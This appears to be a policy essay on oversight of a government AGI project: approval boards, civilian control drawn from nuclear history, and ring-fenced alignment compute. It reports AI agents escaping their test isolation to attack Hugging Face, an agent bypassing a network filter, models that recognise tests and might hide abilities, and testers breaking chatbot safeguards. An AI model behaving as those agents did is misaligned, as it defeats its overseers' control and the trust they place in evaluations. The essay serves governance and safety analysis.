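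That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe". They could not prove it without the photographs. The investigators also described schedule pressure. NASA had promised to finish a core part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. Among other changes, they recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and all waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

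An AGI board could face the same problem. Suppose two members want a test that would take three weeks, but the project's leaders insist on a vote now. If the other members agree to vote, those two members will have only a suspicion to support their objection. The board therefore needs the power to order tests, its own budget to pay for them, and a rule that missing evidence counts against the model. Hastings-Woodhouse would meet part of this need by giving the board the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

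### Safety cases that nobody can write yet

The design's main technical weakness, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, is that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more capable than today's.

In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues distinguished several kinds of argument a developer might make. The simplest is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument works for weak models but fails as they improve. A developer could instead argue that monitoring and isolation would contain the model, or that the model can be trusted to behave well. Events in 2026 weakened the last two arguments.

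OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence about isolation, because a safety case written that week would presumably have relied on those controls. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident is weak evidence about how its released products behave. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

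Trust is hard to establish because models can recognize tests and might hide an ability or behave better during them than in real use. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts published in February 2026, found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, gives an example. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found no flagrant misbehavior in an early version but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. An AGI board that received the same answer from its testers would have to refuse the model under an approval rule, but under a veto rule it would have no finding to object to.

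The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also reports that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now emerge earlier, during development itself. This supports placing checkpoints before and during training. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, of the institute where Brundage works, warns that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Purser's institute has an interest in this point because it campaigns for mandatory audits, but the British agency has no such campaign and reaches a similar view.

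Review could also fall behind if AI systems sped up the project's research. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a 30-fold speedup might require 30 times as many hours of human checking. She wants a fixed limit on how much the project may speed up.

She concludes that following her rules "would effectively delay the development of AGI" until there are scientific breakthroughs. She adds that clear evidence that good testing methods will not arrive soon should be enough to trigger a pause. Critics can reply that a pause would give the lead to a less careful rival, and that leaders who foresee this will never accept the rule. The board could soften the standard by accepting a stated probability of disaster instead of requiring near-certainty of safety. But engineers calculate reactor risks partly from long records of how pumps and valves fail, and AI has no comparable records, so a figure such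 as one in 10,000 would be mostly guesswork.

### The stops of 2026

AI companies stopped some work in 2026, and each time the company itself made the decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, then restarted it, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

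On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The company said it would resume when it was confident in its added safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

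OpenAI therefore decided when to stop and what counted as safe enough to restart. No federal law required anyone else's agreement. President Trump's June order on advanced AI expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as MeriTalk notes.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues, which will make up for some of the delay.

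These stops show that a developer can interrupt training without collapsing, but they are poor evidence that a state project would do so. They were short or partial, and OpenAI's came after it had lost control of its agents. Outsiders also played a part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The victim of an attack by a classified project might never learn who was responsible.

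### Proposed powers over private developers

Several proposals would give the US government a say over private companies' models, and they differ most in who has to act. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has the strictest default, allowing no training of the kind it covers until a new federal department is staffed. Vacancies would hurt developers, who would then press the president to fill them. By contrast, vacancies on the nuclear Safety Board benefited the department it oversees. But a president in a hurry could fill the new department with people who approve everything.

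Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, would also put the burden of proof on companies, but only at release. She wants to bar new models unless their makers prove that they have safeguards against helping people plan violence, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). At her request, the Government Accountability Office tested four common chatbots, and its undercover investigators got past the safeguards on each within about 12 hours. A board could use the same method, since a small team trying to break a safety claim may learn more in a day than reviewers learn from reading it.

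Anthropic's draft federal bill puts the burden of proof on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds that Ackerman criticized, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Since no one can prove much about a new model, a judge might seldom have enough evidence to grant the request.

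Amodei went further on 30 November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the government to be able to halt development temporarily. He would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, adds that officials could block training or use when a model's abilities passed set limits without matching progress in safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to try waiting only 14 days. The difference is understandable, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but it also means Anthropic would gain from a law that slowed everyone equally. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside the company.

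Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This would be a ceiling that a model could not pass even with a good safety case. Their company's policy paper is vaguer about enforcement. OpenAI wants to combine joint action by the companies with government measures that "shift incentives, facilitate monitoring and coordination", and it promises detailed proposals on pacing later.

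Other plans rely on inspection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned November paper, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, much as Pentagon staff work in weapons factories. The framework does not give the examiners power to halt a model. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes outside verifiers licensed by the government and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum fine, a violation lasting a full year would cost a company $365 million, less than half of one percent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it went public in November.

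Most of these powers would weaken if the government owned the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop another part of the executive branch, and courts are wary of disputes between agencies under the same president. A fine would only move money from one government account to another. Inspection would carry over more easily, although the inspectors and the people they inspected would have the same employer. Rules for contractors would work better. If a law made it an offense for a company to start a training run without the board's written approval, its executives would have a personal reason to get that approval, whatever the project's director told them.

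## Civilian rather than military control

A safety board would have to oversee some larger organization, and many people would be alarmed if that organization were the Pentagon. They usually demand civilian control, which can mean civilian leadership, where the people in charge are not serving officers, or civilian ownership, where an agency outside the armed forces holds the technology and decides who may have it. It can also mean limits on what the armed forces may do with the technology, whoever owns it.

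Civilian leadership is the easiest form of civilian control to get and guarantees the least. The Pentagon already has it, because the president and the secretary, who outrank the generals, are civilians. The Super Intelligence Force has it too, since none of its four leaders is a serving officer. Yet ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he would model the force on the Space Force, a branch of the military.

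Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead her board and cites the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic energy in 1945. The committee's members were civilians, though the secretary of war chaired it. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* mistakenly describes them as largely military officials and says they were already working on a law to preserve the armed forces' influence over atomic research.

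### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

That draft law became the May-Johnson bill, which Truman sent to Congress in October 1945. It proposed a part-time commission with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy, and in some circumstances military officers could have held both jobs. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Truman withdrew his support. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) thinks the bill only partly deserved its reputation as a military bill.

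Senator Brien McMahon's alternative became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission five full-time commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Their five-year terms ended in different years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

The commission owned all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and every plant that could make enough for a weapon. Private owners had to give up their material but received compensation, which Ackerman's plan would deny to AI companies. The president also had to transfer the army's bombs, plants, contracts and technical records to the commission.

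The armed forces kept some influence through the Military Liaison Committee, whose members were appointed by the War and Navy departments. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed about military matters. The committee could appeal the commission's decisions to the secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could refer the dispute to the president for a final decision.

The president's powers were much larger. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he set the yearly quantity of fissile material. He could also order the commission to give weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defense required it. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that this power concerns custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons, and that the Act has no rule about using them. Congress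 therefore created civilian ownership without any firm limit on military use.

Congress was more careful about industry. Before the commission could license a new commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. A similar wait before the public release of an AGI system would give Congress time to object, but the release could go ahead if Congress did nothing.

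### How the armed forces got the bombs

Custody hardly mattered at first, because in 1947 the commission had fissile material for only 13 bombs, and none was ready to drop. When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, the country had about 1,000 bombs, and the commission held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, the country had about 18,000, and the armed forces held 90 percent of them.

Presidents made this change through a series of orders, none of which looked decisive on its own:

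- June 1950: Truman let the armed forces keep 90 bomb assemblies, without their nuclear cores, for training.
- April 1951: Truman gave them a small number of complete weapons for the island of Guam. He did not consult the commission first.
- June 1953: Eisenhower released enough nuclear cores to match the assemblies that the armed forces already held.
- August 1955: Eisenhower kept the most powerful of the weapons stationed abroad in the commission's custody.
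- April 1956: Eisenhower agreed that the whole stockpile would pass to the armed forces automatically in an emergency.
- 1959: Eisenhower gave the armed forces full control of all the weapons stationed away from the commission's stores, including the most powerful.

The White House note *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* includes a 1961 history of the dispute, apparently written by the commission itself. According to that history, concerted efforts to defend civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. That June the commission agreed that military officers could serve as its "custodians", so some weapons nominally in civilian custody were held by the military.

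Wellerstein gives several connected causes for the shift from civilian to military custody of the bombs. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, speed seemed vital. Later commissioners also fought the shift less hard than David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who thought the military was far too eager to use atomic weapons. Early bombs had a removable core, which civilians could keep while the air force kept the rest, but later designs sealed everything together. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority.

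The AGI equivalent of custody is holding the files that contain a trained model. A civilian agency could monitor the armed forces' use of a model and cut off their access if they ran it only on the agency's computers, but not if they had their own copy. They would have a good reason to ask for copies, because a military system has to work when its connection fails. A condition meant to preserve civilian ownership would therefore have to require outside approval for each copy. Otherwise a handful of reasonable exceptions could transfer custody to the armed forces, as the orders of the 1950s did with nuclear weapons.

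Civilian custody probably did some good early on. Wellerstein believes Truman and Lilienthal were right to treat the bomb as special, and he suspects a more casual attitude could have led to disaster in Europe or Asia, though this is hard to test. Civilian ownership more clearly failed to keep the stockpile small or prevent an arms race, and the commission did badly as a safety regulator. In 1957 Eisenhower also authorized field commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain situations without asking him.

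Civilians later regained some control over the use of nuclear weapons, although the armed forces kept the weapons. Peter Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a study of civilian control of nuclear weapons, dates this shift to 1959–62. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not arm them without a code from higher authority. Similar locks on an AGI system might limit its military users even after they had a copy, but only if skilled people could not remove them.

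### Where a government could put the project

The main candidates for running a state AGI project are the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and a new agency. The budget figures below are approximate.

| Host | Yearly budget | Security | Secrecy rules | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | $50 billion, about half for nuclear weapons and related work | Guarded laboratories, cleared staff, large computers | A special law for nuclear secrets, ordinary classification for other work | Inspector general, GAO, several committees of Congress |
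| Pentagon | More than $800 billion | Military bases and secure networks | Can restrict a program to a short list of people | Inspector general, GAO, armed services committees |
| Intelligence agencies | $100 billion, with the details mostly secret | Long experience of foreign spying and hacking | Strictest limits on who may know | Inspectors general, intelligence committees that usually meet in private |
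| New agency | Whatever Congress votes | Would have to borrow or build it | Whatever the law provides | Whatever the law provides |

To run a state AGI project, the Energy Department would need far more money than it has for AI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A draft from Senate appropriators would provide about $468 million for work related to the Genesis Mission. Anthropic raised about 170 times that amount when it went public. Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. But the department spread its effort across 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis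 Mission Awards* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has already had to deny that his office is diverting research money to the mission.

This shortage would help people who want safety conditions. The department would have to ask Congress for tens of billions of dollars to start a serious AGI project, and Congress could attach rules to the money. The Pentagon, by contrast, could probably begin with funds it already had.

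The Pentagon does have one advantage in oversight. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the defense secretary must send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security. But she doubts that ordinary inspectors could judge AI risks, and suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

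The intelligence agencies would protect the model best from foreign theft, but outsiders would learn the least about it. These agencies are also not fully separate from the armed forces. The NSA, which would review private models under the American AI Security Act, is part of the Pentagon and has always had a serving officer as its director. The Energy Department is a civilian agency, but it designs and builds the country's nuclear warheads, so an AGI project there could have civilian owners and an entirely military purpose.

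A new agency would let Congress write the rules from the beginning. It could still take over existing operations, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with the army's sites and contractors. NASA, which Congress created as a civilian agency in 1958, also inherited existing laboratories, but the Pentagon kept its own space programs. Congress would have to forbid a parallel military AGI project, or the civilian agency's safety conditions would cover only part of the work.

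### Hammond's Energy Department venture

Samuel Hammond, an economist, proposed civilian oversight in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture overseen by officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety and alignment.

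Hammond sorts AI work into colored tiers. Green work, which covered nearly all commercial products at the time, could continue freely. Orange work, such as building models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, would require confidential disclosure, safety tests and outside audits, and the developer could not publish the model's files. Red work, the riskiest, could take place only in secure, government-owned data centers disconnected from outside networks.

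He does not want the venture to slow down. He wants the government to train models far larger than companies could justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous, to reveal their abilities years in advance. If alignment turned out to be extremely hard, the experiments might provide solid grounds for stopping. He admits they might also produce the superintelligence he fears, but he would rather find out under controlled conditions.

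The plan's budget is now a weak point. Hammond compared GPT-4's estimated training cost, at most $200 million, with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $24 billion in today's money, and thought several billion dollars would be enough to get ahead of industry. Anthropic has since raised more than three times the Manhattan Project's cost in one share sale, so the government would find it much harder to gain years of warning. The plan also makes the same officials responsible for advancing the technology and setting its safety rules, which caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission. Hammond does not say who could refuse a red training run that those officials wanted.

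### Civilians still answer to the president

The main objection to civilian control is that it guards against generals rather than presidents. In the 1950s, presidents gave the nuclear stockpile to the military, and the Atomic Energy Commission complied. A president who wanted to use AGI against political opponents could give orders to a civilian agency as easily as to the Pentagon. Copying the commission would not help much, because the 1946 Act protected its members from removal with the same words that the Supreme Court refused to enforce for the Federal Trade Commission.

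Military officers can act as a check on civilian leaders. During South Korea's 2024 crisis, as Forethought noted, some commanders refused orders from an elected president. American officers also have a legal duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. A civilian agency staffed by loyal appointees might offer less resistance.

Civilian ownership still has some value. Unlike soldiers, researchers at a civilian agency are free to resign, which matters when a project depends on a few hundred specialists. Foreign governments might also find a civilian project less threatening. But these benefits shrink as AI systems take over the specialists' work, and they don't limit what a president may order.

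Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sees the deeper problem as having a single project at all. Since there is "only one President", a single project would work more closely with the government than each of several projects would, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The paper tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

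### One body to train models, others to use them

Forethought suggests that if a government created a single project anyway, the law could restrict its work to pre-training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. The companies would fine-tune the models (train them further for particular uses) and sell access to them.

This would remove much of the project's power over everyone else. The project could not charge monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying. Domestic companies would not race to train larger models, because only the project could do so. A president who wanted the public to depend on a biased model would also need the cooperation of several companies that compete for customers.

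The US nuclear program divided responsibility more crudely. The Atomic Energy Commission made the bombs and the armed forces held them. This gave no protection against the president, who commanded both. Private companies would be harder to command, although the Defense Production Act would still give the president some leverage.

If one body trained the model and companies sold products based on it, every company with a copy of the model's files would be another target for spies. The training body could keep the files and let companies use the model remotely, but it could then watch and interrupt their business. Safety review would also become more complicated. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or add new abilities, so a safety case for the original model would not cover the versions companies sold. Someone would have to check each important version while companies competing to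 release products pressed for quick answers.

The training body would still have the best models, and AI agents to speed up its research. The size of its lead over the companies would matter a great deal. For a world with several AGI projects, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If the leader's effective compute grew fourfold each year, that gap would equal about 20 months of progress. During that time, a president could order the training body to use its advantage in secret.

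Forethought concedes that such rules are easier to reverse than real competition, because the project could survive without following them, and it has seen no plan it considers strong enough. But models that companies already hold are harder to take back, so the law should require the project to share each generation on a fixed schedule from the start, before it has a lead it would want to keep.

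## Money and computing power reserved for alignment research

Whichever body did the training, its alignment researchers would compete for money and computing power with colleagues building stronger models. The project's leaders would divide these resources, and in a race they would usually have an urgent reason to favor the next training run. Some advocates of safety conditions therefore want a ring-fence, a rule that money or computing power set aside for alignment research may not go to anything else.

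Alignment researchers need compute as much as money because they experiment on models. To find out whether a training method makes a model deceptive, they may have to train several versions and run each one thousands of times. Scientists in other fields can rent equipment when their own institution has none to spare, but a secret project would keep its best model on its own guarded machines. If the project's leaders had assigned all those machines to a training run, the alignment team could not rent others to experiment on that model.

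### What the rule has to settle

A law that promised "20 percent for safety" would leave its most important terms undefined, starting with what the 20 percent is a share of. Laboratories use compute for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that begins with 50 percent of its compute on capability research (work that makes models stronger), 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. For that laboratory, reserving 20 percent of all compute would quadruple the safety share, while reserving 20 percent of research compute would raise it only to 11 percent of the total.

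The percentage is hard to justify too. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), would require a quarter of compute once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which GPT-6 Astra has 169. The quarter is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of construction costs, which is weak evidence of how much alignment needs.

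Someone has to define alignment research and certify that a given job qualifies. Monitoring software, protection against hackers and filters for harmful requests make a project safer, but they don't show whether the next model will do what its developers intend. The project's leaders would benefit from a broad definition, so the safety board's staff or an outside auditor should do the certifying.

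The last choice is when to spend the reserve. In Gan's model, spending early is better because safety knowledge reduces every later danger. If the laboratory takes extra safety compute from customers and spends it early, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version with less initial risk. Gan derives these figures from assumed risks and calls the result a conditional scenario, so they are better evidence for spending early than for the size of the benefit.

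The model also bears on whether the chips for alignment research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers does less harm if customers can use all of capability research's chips as soon as that research is finished. If they can't, delaying the research harms them little, and capability research should give up chips too. A state project might have few customers waiting, so most of the chips would probably have to come from capability research, the work its leaders cared about most.

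### How 20 percent can shrink to 2

As a made-up example, suppose a state project has $20 billion a year and 500,000 new chips. Congress reserves 20 percent for alignment research, and its members expect that to mean $4 billion and 100,000 chips.

The project uses 200,000 chips to run finished models for government agencies. Its lawyers decide that the rule covers only the other 300,000, which cuts the reserve to 60,000. A third of those go to security checks and to training that makes the model follow instructions better, which the project needed to do anyway. For the remaining 40,000, the project supplies older chips that had been in storage and run at half the speed. Because the law sets only a yearly average, the alignment team gets a quarter of its compute before the next model finishes training at the end of June and the rest afterwards.

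| Step | Alignment compute, in new chips | Share of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress expected | 100,000 | 20% |
| Leave inference out of the total | 60,000 | 12% |
| Relabel other work | 40,000 | 8% |
| Supply slower chips | 20,000 | 4% |
| Deliver most of it late | 10,000 until July | 2% |

The project could tell Congress at every step that it had met the 20 percent rule. The money for alignment research could shrink in a similar way if the project billed the alignment team for guards, buildings and electricity.

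### Checking where the compute goes

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a method that would close most of these gaps. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and wrote the plan for private companies. A company would log the user, model and hours for every job on its chips. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs, counting anything that improved capabilities as capability work even if it also helped safety. The company would then convert its different chips into one unit, add up idle machines and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example disclosure, capability research takes 64 percent of compute and all other research takes 4 percent.

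Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* by default converts chips into a common unit, equivalents of Nvidia's H100, by comparing their rated operations per second. That measure could overstate the usefulness of an old chip with too little memory for a large model. The project would also have to report monthly, because yearly totals would hide late delivery.

A project could still cheat with chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI development fails unless auditors can account for all of a developer's compute as well as check how it uses the part they can see. Accounting for all the compute would be harder in a state project, which might borrow machines from another secret agency. Sales records would help, since very few firms make the best chips. Auditors might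 also not get enough access. AI companies agreed this autumn to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Officials could cite classification to limit access too.

Larsen and Dean would cap capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI) by a year, and they think even that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. A clear advantage of a cap over a minimum is that leaders gain nothing by withholding chips from the alignment team, because they can't use those chips for more training. A law could include both a cap and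 a minimum.

Not every limit on how developers use their compute helps alignment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes in Townhall that developers use at least 75 percent of their compute to serve users, up from an estimated share of less than 40 percent now. A state project could meet that requirement by running its models for the intelligence agencies, without doing any alignment research.

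### The genome program's reserve

The best-known American reserve of this kind belonged to the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who led the part run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised in 1988 to set aside about 3 percent of its funds for the ethical, legal and social implications of the work. The NIH share later rose to 5 percent, while the Energy Department, the other federal sponsor, spent about 3 percent. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for the NIH. The director could spend less only by certifying to Congress that too few proposals had passed scientific review.

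The money paid for research on genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, consent to testing, and how doctors should explain results to patients, and also for teaching materials and conferences. It created a field of study that had barely existed, but it had much less effect on policy. The program mostly gave grants to university scholars, and nobody in government had to act on their findings. Its advisory working group had no independent budget, and the chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 after disagreements over the group's independence. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment until 2008, five years after the project ended.

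The scholars' work informed the long debate before that law, so some of its influence is hard to trace. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because these scholars studied the consequences of a technology, while alignment researchers would be trying to change the technology itself. Still, the reserve worked well as a budget rule but did little to change decisions. An alignment team with a guaranteed budget could have just as little influence unless its findings counted at the checkpoints.

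### What AI companies promised and moved

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. ConductAtlas, which analyzes companies' published terms, notes that OpenAI did not specify in the pledge how it would measure the compute or how anyone could verify it.

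The pledge also covered only OpenAI's compute "to date", so the total stayed fixed while the company kept growing. If we assume that OpenAI's compute has tripled every year since, the pledged amount equaled about 0.7 percent of the company's compute by mid-2026.

OpenAI dissolved the team within a year and moved its members to other groups. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a backseat to new products, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. He also said the team had struggled to get compute. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history on a personal website, attributes that struggle to commercial training. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team had never received its promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

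After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI made alignment a higher priority. Sam Altman said in August, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. The 20 percent figure that circulated this time was the extra compute used to monitor the models, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. It applies only to the monitored work and is not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. If a reserve for alignment research is loosely defined, a project could count monitoring compute toward it.

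In September OpenAI said it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. This may be much more compute than the 20 percent it pledged in 2023, because the two percentages are of very different totals. If the new figure refers to all of OpenAI's compute, and that compute has tripled every year, 5 percent of it is almost seven times the amount pledged. Outsiders have no audited accounts to check this.

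Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to* reports that, alongside its delay of pre-training, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and in November began moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Their new work covers alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so the number who do alignment research may be much smaller. Moving senior staff is harder to fake than relabeling a computing job, because colleagues notice when a team loses its leader. But the company can move them back whenever it wants, and a state project's director could do the same unless a law prevented it.

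### When appropriations law makes a reserve binding

Congress controls federal spending through appropriations acts, and an instruction's legal force depends on where Congress writes it. If an act requires that "not less than $4 billion" go to alignment research, the agency must obey. The committees that draft these acts also publish reports on how they expect agencies to spend the money. These reports are not law, but agencies usually follow them because they will need the committees' support for next year's funding.

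In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Indian Health Service could close a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest and spend the money on other things, and that courts could not review its choice. Congressional committees knew of the program and expected it to continue, but Congress had given the agency a lump sum and never named the program in an act. If a 20 percent reserve for alignment research appeared only in a committee report, an agency could likewise spend that money on other things.

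Even when Congress sets aside a clear amount for alignment research, a department may be able to transfer the money elsewhere. Congress lets some departments move a limited sum between accounts, and the Pentagon's limit is billions of dollars a year. In 2019 the Pentagon used this power to move $2.5 billion to a wall on the Mexican border, although Congress had approved far less for the wall than President Trump wanted. The Supreme Court let construction continue while the lawsuits went on. An alignment reserve would need a clause barring transfers out of it.

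A president might also refuse to spend the money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after Richard Nixon withheld billions that it had approved. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress and may hold the money back for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress does nothing, he must release the money.

In 2025 the Trump administration found a way to reverse that default. In late August it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so near the end of the fiscal year on 30 September that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. GAO, Congress's auditor, considered this tactic illegal. A federal judge ordered the administration to commit the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended his order, reasoning provisionally that the 1974 act probably did not let the aid groups sue, and the money expired. GAO can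 sue under the act, but it did not do so over this money.

Others did better when a law gave them a specific claim to the money. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued that year over electric vehicle charger funding, which a 2021 law distributed by formula. In June a judge in Seattle ordered the administration to release the money to fourteen of the states.

GAO found that the NIH had illegally held back research grants early in 2025. The NIH had spent nearly its whole budget by the end of the fiscal year, but it made fewer new grants because it paid for several years of some grants at once. A reserve can therefore meet its dollar target and still support less research than Congress intended.

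This history suggests that the law should state the amount of the reserve, forbid transfers, keep the money available until the project spends it, and give a named research body the right to sue for it. The law could also tie the reserve to money the president wants by barring any spending on a new training run until the alignment team has received its share for the previous quarter. Officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not made available risk prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutors seem never to have used it.

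Congress would need a separate clause to reserve compute, because the Impoundment Control Act covers money but not hours on a government's chips. Congress could require the project to buy the alignment team its own cluster, which leaders could not borrow without someone noticing. These measures would not apply to a project that began with compulsory orders to private companies and needed no new appropriation. In that case, the government would have to reserve the money and compute in those orders or in the companies' contracts.

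### Whether the research would make the project safer

Critics can fairly say that a reserve measures effort rather than results. A project might spend 20 percent of its resources on alignment for five years and still have no idea how to control its best model. Gan's model does not settle this, since it assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces risk. Defenders can reply that no other condition supplies this research. An approval rule can stop a dangerous model, but someone still has to develop the methods that would justify approval. The reserve also needs the approval rule, because otherwise leaders could present their spending as a safety case.

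There may also be too few qualified people to use so much compute. The genome law let the director spend less when good proposals were scarce. In an AGI project, a similar exception would give leaders a reason to delay hiring or approving researchers, because the unused chips would go back to training. Unused compute should therefore stay in the reserve, even if it sits idle for a while. AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would ease the shortage of people but mean relying on the systems under study.

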